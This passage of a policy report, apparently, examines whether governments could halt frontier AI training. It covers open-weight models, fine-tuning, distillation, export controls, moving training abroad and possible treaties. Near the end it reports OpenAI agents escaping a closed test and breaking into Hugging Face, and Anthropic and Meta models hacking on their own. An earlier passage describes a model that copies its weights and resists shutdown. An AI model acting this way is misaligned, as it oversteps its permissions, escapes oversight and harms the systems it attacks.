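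The argument for restricting research early is that researchers will still know a published method even if a government later confiscates companies' chips. Barnett would restrict only research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or easier to train across many small sites. Officials could keep track of the leading researchers and interview them regularly. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a secret programme that recruited many of them might not stay secret for long.

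Restrictions on research would face serious difficulties. Researchers could move to a country that does not cooperate. States may refuse to open classified research programmes to foreign inspectors, and then even a state with no such programme could not prove that it had none. It would also be hard to decide which work to forbid. For example, a better way of filtering training data might remove instructions for making weapons and also make the model cheaper to train. NIH's staff could not agree on which biology projects were dangerous even though they had every proposal on file, and AI companies do not have to file their research proposals with anyone.

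Restricting methods that save compute would also have drawbacks, because these methods make AI cheaper for hospitals, universities and poorer countries and reduce the electricity it uses. In the United States, a ban on publishing research would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. An order for a handful of companies to stop certain projects and keep the results private would be easier to defend, and it might be enough for a halt of a few months. A ban that lasted years would also have to cover universities, start-ups and independent programmers.

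AI agents would make interviews with researchers less useful. Barnett warns that restrictions on people would be far less effective once models could automate their work, and that such models could drive rapid progress through inference alone. A government could respond by ordering companies to block the use of their models for this research and to keep records of what their agents do. This would be easier in one way than supervising people, because an agent's work leaves logs on the company's servers. But the order would not cover someone running a capable, downloaded open-weight model on privately owned chips.

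## What could people still do with models already trained?

During a halt on training, people could keep running the models they already have, and could make many of them considerably better without a new frontier training run. In early December 2026, the best downloadable model scored about as well as the best commercial model of three months earlier. Much of this work could therefore happen outside any company's control.

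### Why a government can't recall a released model

The leading open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the company posted the weights on Hugging Face in November for anyone to run independently. The model's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed to four bits each, according to a Chinese news report, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). The compressed version is somewhat larger than the roughly one terabyte that Barnett gave for the top open models earlier in the year. It takes about three hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit a second.

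The model is too big for a home computer, but it does not need a data center. The compressed weights would fill the memory of at least 18 H100 chips, slightly more than the 16 that an owner could keep unregistered under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. H200s have more memory, so about a dozen would be enough, and their owner would not have to register them. A patient user might even run the model without AI chips, on an ordinary server with enough memory, which no registry of AI chips would include. The model uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, so the server would have to read about 52 gigabytes per token. At 500 gigabytes a second, a realistic speed for a good server, it could write at most ten tokens a second, which is slow for a company but usable for one person.

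An order to Hugging Face would not recover copies that people had already downloaded. Even if a model has never left its developer, nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". Developers train a model as many copies spread over different chips, and they save versions during training. Tamper-proof logs might not be enough, because an attacker can sometimes recover weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, and the developer is best placed to do this. A government could therefore watch a company erase a dangerous model and still be unable to convince a rival state that no copy survived. At a minimum, Barnett would monitor what the developer ran from then on, although a copy could have leaked before the monitoring began.

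A future model might also spread on its own, if it could obtain computing power, copy its weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut it down. Barnett cites a report from RAND, an American research organisation, that considers extreme responses such as shutting down the internet or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions. Even these might fail, because some data centers are shielded against such pulses.

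If a model is closed, meaning people can use it only through the company's own service, the company can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. Anyone with the weights can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

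### How far the open models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026. Raschka measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as the open model on the Progress Index v1, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

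By this method, the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release.

Most other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI used an index that combines many benchmarks to compare the leading open model on each day from January to May 2026 with past closed models. It counted the open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one was significantly better. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separated public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Two other comparisons cover only cybersecurity. One uses AISI's tests, and the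 other uses an Epoch AI index that Barry describes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Measure | Leading open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Index, December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | Best on each day | 4 months on average; 6 if the open model's score must be higher |
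| Length of tasks, September 2026 (Mozilla) | Trend across models | 4.4 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models*) | Several | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models*) | Several | 8 to 10 months |
| Cybersecurity, July 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The 93-day figure probably underestimates the real gap. Open models do worse on private tests, and Epoch AI thinks their developers may tune them more aggressively to the public ones. The comparisons also leave out some of the strongest closed models, which their developers hold back. Still, even the longest lag in the table is under a year.

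The gap in cybersecurity had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had stayed about the same after narrowing. On three new simulated networks, Kimi did about as well as a closed Anthropic model from June.

These lags come from a period when both closed and open developers were training new models. If a halt stopped only the closed developers, the open ones would probably reach today's frontier within months. If it stopped both, the public would be left with models like Kimi K3.1 Pro and whatever people could add to them.

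### Improving a finished model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on far fewer examples than the original run used. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a large-scale example. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as an existing model, Kimi K3, with substantially more post-training, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of subject areas. The score on the company's own test of long coding tasks rose from 56 to 61 percent. 问舟 reports a similar gain in Agent Arena, a ranking based on people's real work with AI agents, where the model's margin over the average rose from 0.9 to 5.1 percentage points.

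Those gains are modest, but post-training can produce much larger ones. OpenAI's earlier jump from GPT-4o to o3 came with almost no change in pre-training loss. A halt that stopped only pre-training would leave room for another jump like that, so it matters whether the order also covers post-training.

Few owners of open weights could pay for post-training on Moonshot's scale. But even the draft treaty's strict limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training would let someone train Kimi K3.1 Pro on about 160 billion tokens of new text, assuming six operations per active parameter per token. Reinforcement learning would reach the limit faster, because the model also has to generate its own attempts.

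Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. It can take very little computing power. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a version of Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that it had trained on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by DeepSeek's much larger R1 model. The student solved 73 percent of the problems in a hard American mathematics competition, compared with 47 percent when DeepSeek instead gave the same base model a long course of reinforcement learning. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the student went through them twice, the training took about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in three days.

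If a halt left closed models in service, people could also train other models on their outputs, which is called distillation. The closed models' owners could limit this by blocking customers who seemed to be collecting training data, but they would have to tell those customers apart from ordinary heavy users. Distillation could bring open models closer to the best models trained before the halt, but it would be less likely to take them further, because a distilled model mostly learns what the original can already do.

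A student model may also fail to learn skills that its teacher refuses to demonstrate. In a joint test by the British and American governments, Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. The teachers' safeguards could have blocked answers to such tasks, but this explanation is a guess about how Moonshot trained the model.

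Better tools can improve a model without changing its weights. In 2024, researchers at Princeton University gave GPT-4 Turbo a set of simple commands for searching, editing and testing code. With these commands, the model fixed 12.5 percent of a large set of real software bugs, compared with 1.3 percent when it only read the relevant files and wrote an answer. Such tools are ordinary software that anyone can write and share, so a limit on training compute would not affect them.

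A user can also let the model run for longer. It can reason through more steps before it answers, or it can make many separate attempts and keep the best. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each independent attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, ten attempts give a 40 percent chance of at least one success and fifty give 92 percent. In another 2024 experiment, researchers tested an open-weight DeepSeek model on a set of software bugs. It fixed 16 percent of them with one attempt at each, and fixed 56 percent at least once with 250 attempts at each. The best system of the time, which was built on closed models, fixed 43 percent with one attempt at each.

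Having a model attempt the same task many times works best where a computer can check the answers, for example by running software tests. Without a check, the user still has to find the one good answer among 250. Repetition also helps little with tasks far beyond the model. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, it takes about 7,000 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success.

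Using more compute to run a model also brings diminishing returns. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives a pattern that experiments had already found, in which accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. If ten times the compute adds five percentage points, the next five points take a hundred times the original amount. Someone with a dozen chips can make the first gains but would soon need either a large cluster, which inspectors could find, or much more time.

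The same budget buys more runs on cheap open models. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 on either of two closed Anthropic models and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, or about 70 open runs for the price of one closed run. But the DeepSeek model was weaker on the long tasks AISI was testing, so the extra attempts would not always make up the difference.

### Would a training halt aim at the wrong target?

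If investigators traced a disaster to an open-weight model, the same person, or an imitator, could run the same weights the next day despite a ban on new training runs, perhaps with better tools. No halt on training can remove the capabilities that open weights already give people. Measures against the particular harm, such as repairing the software flaws the model had exploited or screening orders for synthetic DNA, would provide more immediate protection. AISI values the lag between closed and open models because it gives defenders some time to prepare.

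On the other hand, open-weight models also come from large training runs. If their makers had to stop these runs, the capabilities available to anyone could improve only through fine-tuning, distillation, tools and running existing models for longer. A disaster involving one open model would then be a reason to ensure that nobody published a stronger one.

Whether a halt would do this depends on where the government set the ceiling, because open developers often use much less compute than closed ones. According to Epoch AI's data, training Kimi K2.5, a leading open model of January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August, took about eleven times as much (6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, on a speculative estimate), but its capability score was only slightly higher, at 150 against 148. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would have allowed both models, while one of 10^25 would have banned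 only GPT-5. Training a model like Kimi K2.5 in 90 days would take about 1,900 chips at the speed assumed earlier.

Newer open models are larger. A model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 104 billion active parameters, would reach 10^25 FLOP after pre-training on about 16 trillion tokens, roughly as many as DeepSeek-V3 used. It would need 160 trillion to reach 10^26. A ceiling of 10^25 would therefore probably stop the next model of this size, but a ceiling of 10^26 probably would not, unless post-training added a great deal of compute. An emergency halt at 10^26 is easier to justify and police, but it could hold back closed developers while open ones caught up. This problem would get worse each year as the compute needed to train a model of a given capability fell. Most of the leading open developers are also Chinese, so an American order would not bind them.

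A government could instead let developers train models but forbid them to publish the weights. The models anyone can download would then get no more capable unless someone stole or leaked a better one, and officials could enforce the ban without measuring how much computation developers used in training. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

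There are good reasons to hesitate before banning open-weight models. AISI worries about misuse but also lists benefits: users can keep their data private, adapt a model to their own work and rely on it not to change, and some safety research needs the weights. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a small model that runs on the phone without a signal. A ban limited to the strongest models would spare such tools but remove the cheapest alternative to a handful of large companies.

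Developers could also try to make open models safer before releasing them. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before publishing the weights. However, AISI found in December that the model still matched the best closed models of June on simulated attacks. It might have done even better had the data been left in, but a government could not treat removing such data as a substitute for controlling release.

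### What control of inference would take

If existing models were too dangerous to leave alone, a government would have to control inference. Barnett describes how inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as weapons development or AI research, or check that chips were running only approved models. Either way, the government would have to monitor every cluster that could run a dangerous model, even small ones, and Barnett warns that this may be prohibitively difficult.

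Ansari's *Beyond Training* (September 2026), the fullest survey of the available methods, rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring what models do, verifying which model is running, and enforcing rules. The ratings range from methods providers could deploy now to ideas nobody has built. A second rater checked seven of the mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. Fifteen of the twenty rely on technology already in commercial use.

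Ansari finds that the mechanisms are this ready only if the provider cooperates and the users have no more than moderate skills and resources. Under those conditions, they seem more advanced than the tools for telling training from inference. Ansari considers cheating by the developer, the company that runs the model, the user, and someone who fine-tunes it. For example, a user might spread a forbidden project over many false accounts, or a provider might lie about which model it is running. None of the twenty mechanisms is adequate if the provider is a capable state. Fine-tuning also removes the safeguards inside a model, although filters and identity checks on a provider's platform can survive it.

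The ratings cover models that large commercial providers run for their customers. Methods that depend on a provider stop working when people run open weights on their own machines. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* likewise argues that no lab can enforce guardrails after a model is downloaded.

Inspectors would also have far more to watch with inference than with large training runs, which only a few dozen known sites could host. A dozen H200s can hold Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 have the computing power of more than 1.5 million such clusters. Most of these chips sit in large data centers, where a government could regulate the owners, but the rest would be enough to run a great many copies of the model.

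Users are harder to deal with than machines. A training run usually has one large customer who rents thousands of chips for weeks, so it is practical for a cloud company to ask who that customer is and what the chips are for. Inference consists of a huge number of small requests, many of them from other programs. Checking them means reading what people ask, which Ansari sees as a greater threat to privacy than monitoring a training run.

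A government could intrude less by monitoring only the heaviest users of cloud services. That would cover the largest uses of repeated attempts and long reasoning, because these need many chips. It would miss anyone who could do the damage with a single copy of a model, and strict cloud checks would give that person a reason to buy hardware instead.

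## Would training move to other countries?

Frontier training could continue despite a national halt in three ways. A company could move its training runs to foreign data centers it already uses, another country could attract the company's researchers and investors, or a rival state could continue its own program. Moving runs takes days or weeks, but the home government can usually still give the company orders. Building up a new host country takes about two years and needs chips that the United States and a few allies control. A rival state loses no time, and China is the only one already training models near the frontier.

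| Route | What has to move | How long it takes | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company uses foreign data centers | Data, code and weights | Days to weeks, if enough chips are free | Orders from the home government |
| A new country hosts frontier training | Chips, money and researchers | About two years for a large new site | American licences for the chips |
| A rival state carries on | Nothing | No time | Its own supply of chips |

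### Data centers that companies already use

Moving a training run mostly means moving files. A half-trained model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro would take up perhaps 40 terabytes, including the extra data needed to resume training. A ten-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer that in about nine hours.

Finding free chips in another country is harder. If 72 percent of the world's AI compute is in the United States and 10 percent in China, the remaining 18 percent came to about 3.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That would be enough for more than a hundred 90-day runs of 10^26 FLOP if all of it could be used, but much of it is in small sites or serves other customers. In June 2026, the only known sites outside the United States and China that could host even one such run were in Malaysia, Indonesia and Portugal.

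Chinese companies have already shown that training can move to other countries. American export controls kept them from buying the best Nvidia chips, so they rented them abroad. ServerNews, a Russian trade site relaying the *South China Morning Post*, put this rented compute at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the vast majority of Moonshot AI's Nvidia chips were in data centers outside China, and that they were vital to training Kimi K3.

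An American company would have more trouble moving a training run abroad, because the US government could forbid the run wherever it took place. American sanctions on Cuba and Iran already bind the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and a training halt could use similar wording. A halt that covered only data centers in the United States would be much weaker, since Microsoft, Google and Amazon own large sites abroad and could move training to them.

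### A new host country

A country that wanted to take over frontier training would need a very large data center. Epoch AI finds that developers can start with empty land and have the biggest ones running in under two years. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia went up at a similar pace, with crews clearing land in October 2023 and the first building running in June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Later buildings took about two years on average from the start of construction on the shell to full operation. Reusing an existing building is faster. In 2024 xAI fitted out a disused factory in Memphis with 100,000 chips in 122 days, by the company's account, but it already had the chips on order.

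The Gulf states are the most likely hosts because they have money, land and cheap energy. The Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates alone would be large enough for frontier runs. The table compares it with Horinger and the largest American site, assuming the same speed as before (4 × 10^14 operations per second for each H100-equivalent) and a single run using the whole site.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Days for 10^26 FLOP | Days for 10^27 FLOP |
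|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, November 2026 | 81,000 | 36 | 357 |
| Huawei Horinger, early 2028 (projected) | 141,000 | 21 | 205 |
| Stargate UAE, around the end of 2026 (projected) | 250,000 | 12 | 116 |
| Stargate UAE, 2028 (projected) | 2,000,000 | 1.4 | 14 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee, late November 2026 | 1,475,000 | 2 | 20 |

All of the Gulf's large projects depend on American permission. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each, and it can refuse to authorise more. Each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so each company can buy the equivalent of about 87,000 H100s, a little more than Horinger has.

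A host country could not easily buy AI chips from China instead. Huawei is the main alternative to the American designers, but Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company has put off selling its AI chips abroad.

Researchers can move faster than chips, but an AI researcher who moves to a country without a large cluster cannot train a frontier model there. A biologist can often find a usable laboratory abroad, as the Harvard group did at Porton Down. The AI researcher could still improve training methods abroad, as Barnett fears, so a government might try to forbid such work. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred American citizens and residents from helping China's advanced chip factories without a licence, and American toolmakers pulled their staff out within days. A similar rule for training would bind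 Americans but not the many foreign researchers at American companies, who could go home.

Sites take time to build, so the halting government has a fair amount of warning. A site that is nearly finished when the disaster happens, as the one in the UAE may be, is harder to deal with.

### How far American law follows the chips

The United States claims authority over advanced AI chips almost everywhere, including chips that never enter the country. It does so under the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. TSMC's factories in Taiwan use both, so the rule applies to the Nvidia chips they make.

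In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to use this authority to create a worldwide quota system. Its AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers and required licences for some model weights as well as for chips. Most countries would have been allowed about 50,000 H100s through 2027, or the equivalent in other chips, though approved companies could have exceeded that limit. That is enough for one 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP at a time, so the rule would have made it hard for a new country to host frontier training without American consent.

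The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026. The new regulation, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), keeps the worldwide controls on chips but removes the export category for weights. Officials who want to control a particular model's weights now have to use narrower tools, such as the letter they sent Anthropic in June.

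The November regulation restricts rented computing. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the data center's owner switches to such customers later.

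Under the regulation, compute is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. A Chinese company renting that many would need about seven months to train a model like Kimi K2.5. Sites that share work over a network count as one, so a company cannot stay under the limit by splitting a run among linked buildings.

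Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt, although the exporter has to report the sales. The exemption makes sense for a policy aimed at China, but it would weaken a training halt because OpenAI or Microsoft could expand in Malaysia more easily than a local company could. A government that halted training at home would have to close the exemption on the same day.

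American law has much less power over chips that are already abroad. Foreign data centers that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's claims about these older arrangements contestable. The threat is serious for a cloud company that hopes to buy the next generation of chips, and Parekh reports that Moonshot has dropped a planned $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. The threat would matter less to someone who needed the existing chips for only one more training run.

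### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a Singapore data-center company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business. Tom's Hardware reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed had become Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia and had imported more hardware than its declared data centers seemed able to hold. American officials suspected that some of the chips had gone to China.

The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, and the next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and questioned the chief executive.

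The inquiry then slowed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, relays a *New York Times* account, based on unnamed officials, that the Commerce Department stopped its work after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the investigators. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* adds that the Justice Department, which was running a criminal investigation, requested the pause, and that the Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and says it got little.

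On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a trade blacklist (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). It also listed six other companies, including a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Anyone who wants to sell them American technology now needs a licence, which officials will normally refuse. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the order cites a risk of diversion but does not claim that any took place. Prosecutors had announced no charges by the start of December.

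Whatever happened to the chips, the timing counts against relying on export controls for a halt. The blacklisting came at least 22 months after the inquiry began, long enough for seven consecutive 90-day training runs. Nvidia acted fastest, about a month after the request for records, but its action applied only to new sales.

Megaspeed is one of many cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations suggest were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Since much smuggling goes undetected, it estimates a true total between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI compute in China.

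### What China could do alone

Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* uses Epoch AI's database of notable models to show that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models. If the United States stopped, China would be the only large developer left. China had very roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which in theory is enough for about 60 runs of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, or six of 10^27.

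China's sites are much smaller than America's, though. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and Huawei's chip sales to estimate that Horinger held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. Together, these have the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Of the other Chinese sites they examined, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

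That gave Horinger about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in early November. By the end of the month Colossus 2 had grown, and the figure was closer to 5.5 percent. Even at the bottom of the range, Horinger could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 80 days if Huawei's chips spend as little time idle as Nvidia's do. China can therefore train models above California's threshold on its own hardware, but it would struggle to match the largest American runs.

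China has enough electricity but too few chips, because memory is scarce. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of Chinese power generation that could help narrow the gap with the US. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory is 1/73 of Nvidia's in 2026, rising to 1/11 in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. By then, Nvidia should get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte, so the computing power Huawei produces in 2028 would be about 1 percent of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11 percent.

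Chinese companies can do a lot with the chips they have. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. If those chips were as fast as the 910C, the cluster was equivalent to about 38,000 H100s, slightly more than a 10^26 FLOP training run would need to finish in 90 days.

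American policy could also quickly change the balance of computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that selling China three million H200 chips in one year would give it more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 at the earliest. But Parekh reports that Nvidia stopped all sales to China on 17 November, and that Beijing had already been blocking imports of Nvidia's chips.

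### Terms for a joint halt

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which sets the lowest of the proposed limits on training, is meant to let rivals stop together. A coalition led by the United States and China would apply the same limits to all its members, who would inspect one another's chips. Factories would send new AI chips only to monitored data centers. Other states could join, and members would pressure those that refused.

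Barnett thinks trade and diplomatic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough against a few holdouts with small stocks of chips. These might not stop a holdout with enough hidden chips for a large run. A state that expected a treaty would have a reason to stockpile chips beforehand, and any state might refuse to open its military data centers. Scher and colleagues themselves say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

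The closest precedent is the inspection of nuclear missiles under the START treaties between the United States and Russia. New START, in force from 2011, limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each missile and bomber had its own identifying number, and each side could make up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases. The two countries made 328 inspections. Under an earlier system that went further, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia from 1988 to 2009 and checked what came out of its gate. Inspectors could similarly watch the few plants that package AI chips.

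A quota of 18 visits a year would be low for data centers because, unlike a missile, a cluster can change function between visits and could start a forbidden run the day after inspectors leave. Joint inspectors would also have to tell training from inference, whereas START inspectors didn't have to identify computations.

The START system also depended on relations between the United States and Russia. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of covid-19 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. China never joined the treaty and has declined to join nuclear arms talks with the two countries. But it admits international inspectors to its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it does not reject foreign inspection on principle.

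### China's position and the declarations of 2026

China's government has called for international rules on AI but not for a halt. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. It also opposes using "technological monopolies" to disrupt the supply chain, an objection plainly aimed at American export controls. In July 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai, with much of the emphasis on giving poorer countries access to the technology. A treaty that capped training while the United States kept its export controls would leave China at a permanent disadvantage, and Chinese diplomats would probably demand chips or an end to the controls in return for agreeing to it.

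*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, blames the controls for blocking agreement. It argues that the United States turned control of compute from a safety measure into a weapon against one country, and that no safety rules can work without China. The essay may put too much weight on the controls, since the two governments distrusted each other long before 2022. But the conflict it identifies is real, because the tools that would let the United States enforce a joint halt are the ones it has been using to hold China back. Beijing therefore has reason to suspect any proposal that relies on them.

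The international agreements of late 2026 are much weaker than the draft treaty. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines and no common limit on risk.

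On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will pursue it through its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, which makes it a more useful forum than the Paris group. So far none of the three efforts includes a limit on training runs. Shared reporting of incidents could still help governments agree whether a disaster called for one.

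### Losing the lead or using the supply chain

Opponents of a unilateral halt say it would let rivals take the lead. According to the report Parekh cites, researchers at DeepSeek privately estimated in October that the best American models were about three to six months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and thought the gap could grow to nine months if they could no longer train on the outputs of American models. A six-month halt could therefore erase most of the American lead, and a year-long halt could erase all of it.

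Chinese developers, however, would have no new American models to learn from during a halt, and they would have to pass the frontier with about a seventh of the compute. American companies would keep their chips and could add more, so they could restart with larger clusters. A short halt seems likely to do less harm than its opponents suggest, unless AI can soon automate AI research. In that case, a few months with the better model might produce a lead that nobody could close, which is what most worries people on both sides of the argument.

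Supporters of a halt reply that a few states already have close to a veto. No country can build a new frontier cluster from the most advanced chips without Dutch lithography machines, factories in Taiwan and memory from South Korea or the United States. If those governments acted together, only China could replace the chips, and only in small numbers. The American and Chinese governments together could go further, because they have direct authority over almost all the companies that train frontier models.

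China could also restrict materials the AI industry needs, though. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares China with the G7 countries and their partners at eight layers of the industry. The G7 countries and their partners dominate chips and cloud computing, while China dominates critical raw materials and leads in energy. According to the Cairo Review, China answered earlier American controls by banning exports of some critical minerals and rare earths, which threatened production at carmakers.

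The supply-chain veto is therefore strong against a new host in the Gulf or Southeast Asia, which could not get chips any other way. It is weak against China in the first year or two, because China could train on the chips it already has. Using the veto against China could also be dangerous. The Cairo Review warns that if Beijing thought American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough with chips made in Taiwan, it might act against the island in ways it would not otherwise consider. That would endanger the factories on which the veto mostly depends.

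## What did governments do after the AI incidents of 2026?

No government appears to have ordered a frontier developer to stop training in response to the AI incidents of 2026. OpenAI paused some of its own training twice. The US government mainly asked developers for tests, reports and stronger internal controls, and left most of these voluntary.

The 2026 incidents were only a partial test of political will, because they were serious but not a mass-casualty disaster. No one reported a death, or damage anywhere near the $1 billion threshold for catastrophe in California's law. The incidents therefore show how politicians react to a near miss. A near miss can be enough to prompt a pause, since the laboratory mishaps that led to the 2014 funding pause killed nobody, though that pause covered research the government was paying for.

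### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed autonomous hacks by their models. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), only OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed test. In the other cases, the models already had internet access, by design or by mistake.

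OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the next steps on 18 August. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra, an unreleased model that might have reached the company's highest category of cybersecurity risk. Smaller training runs continued, partly to test the new safeguards.

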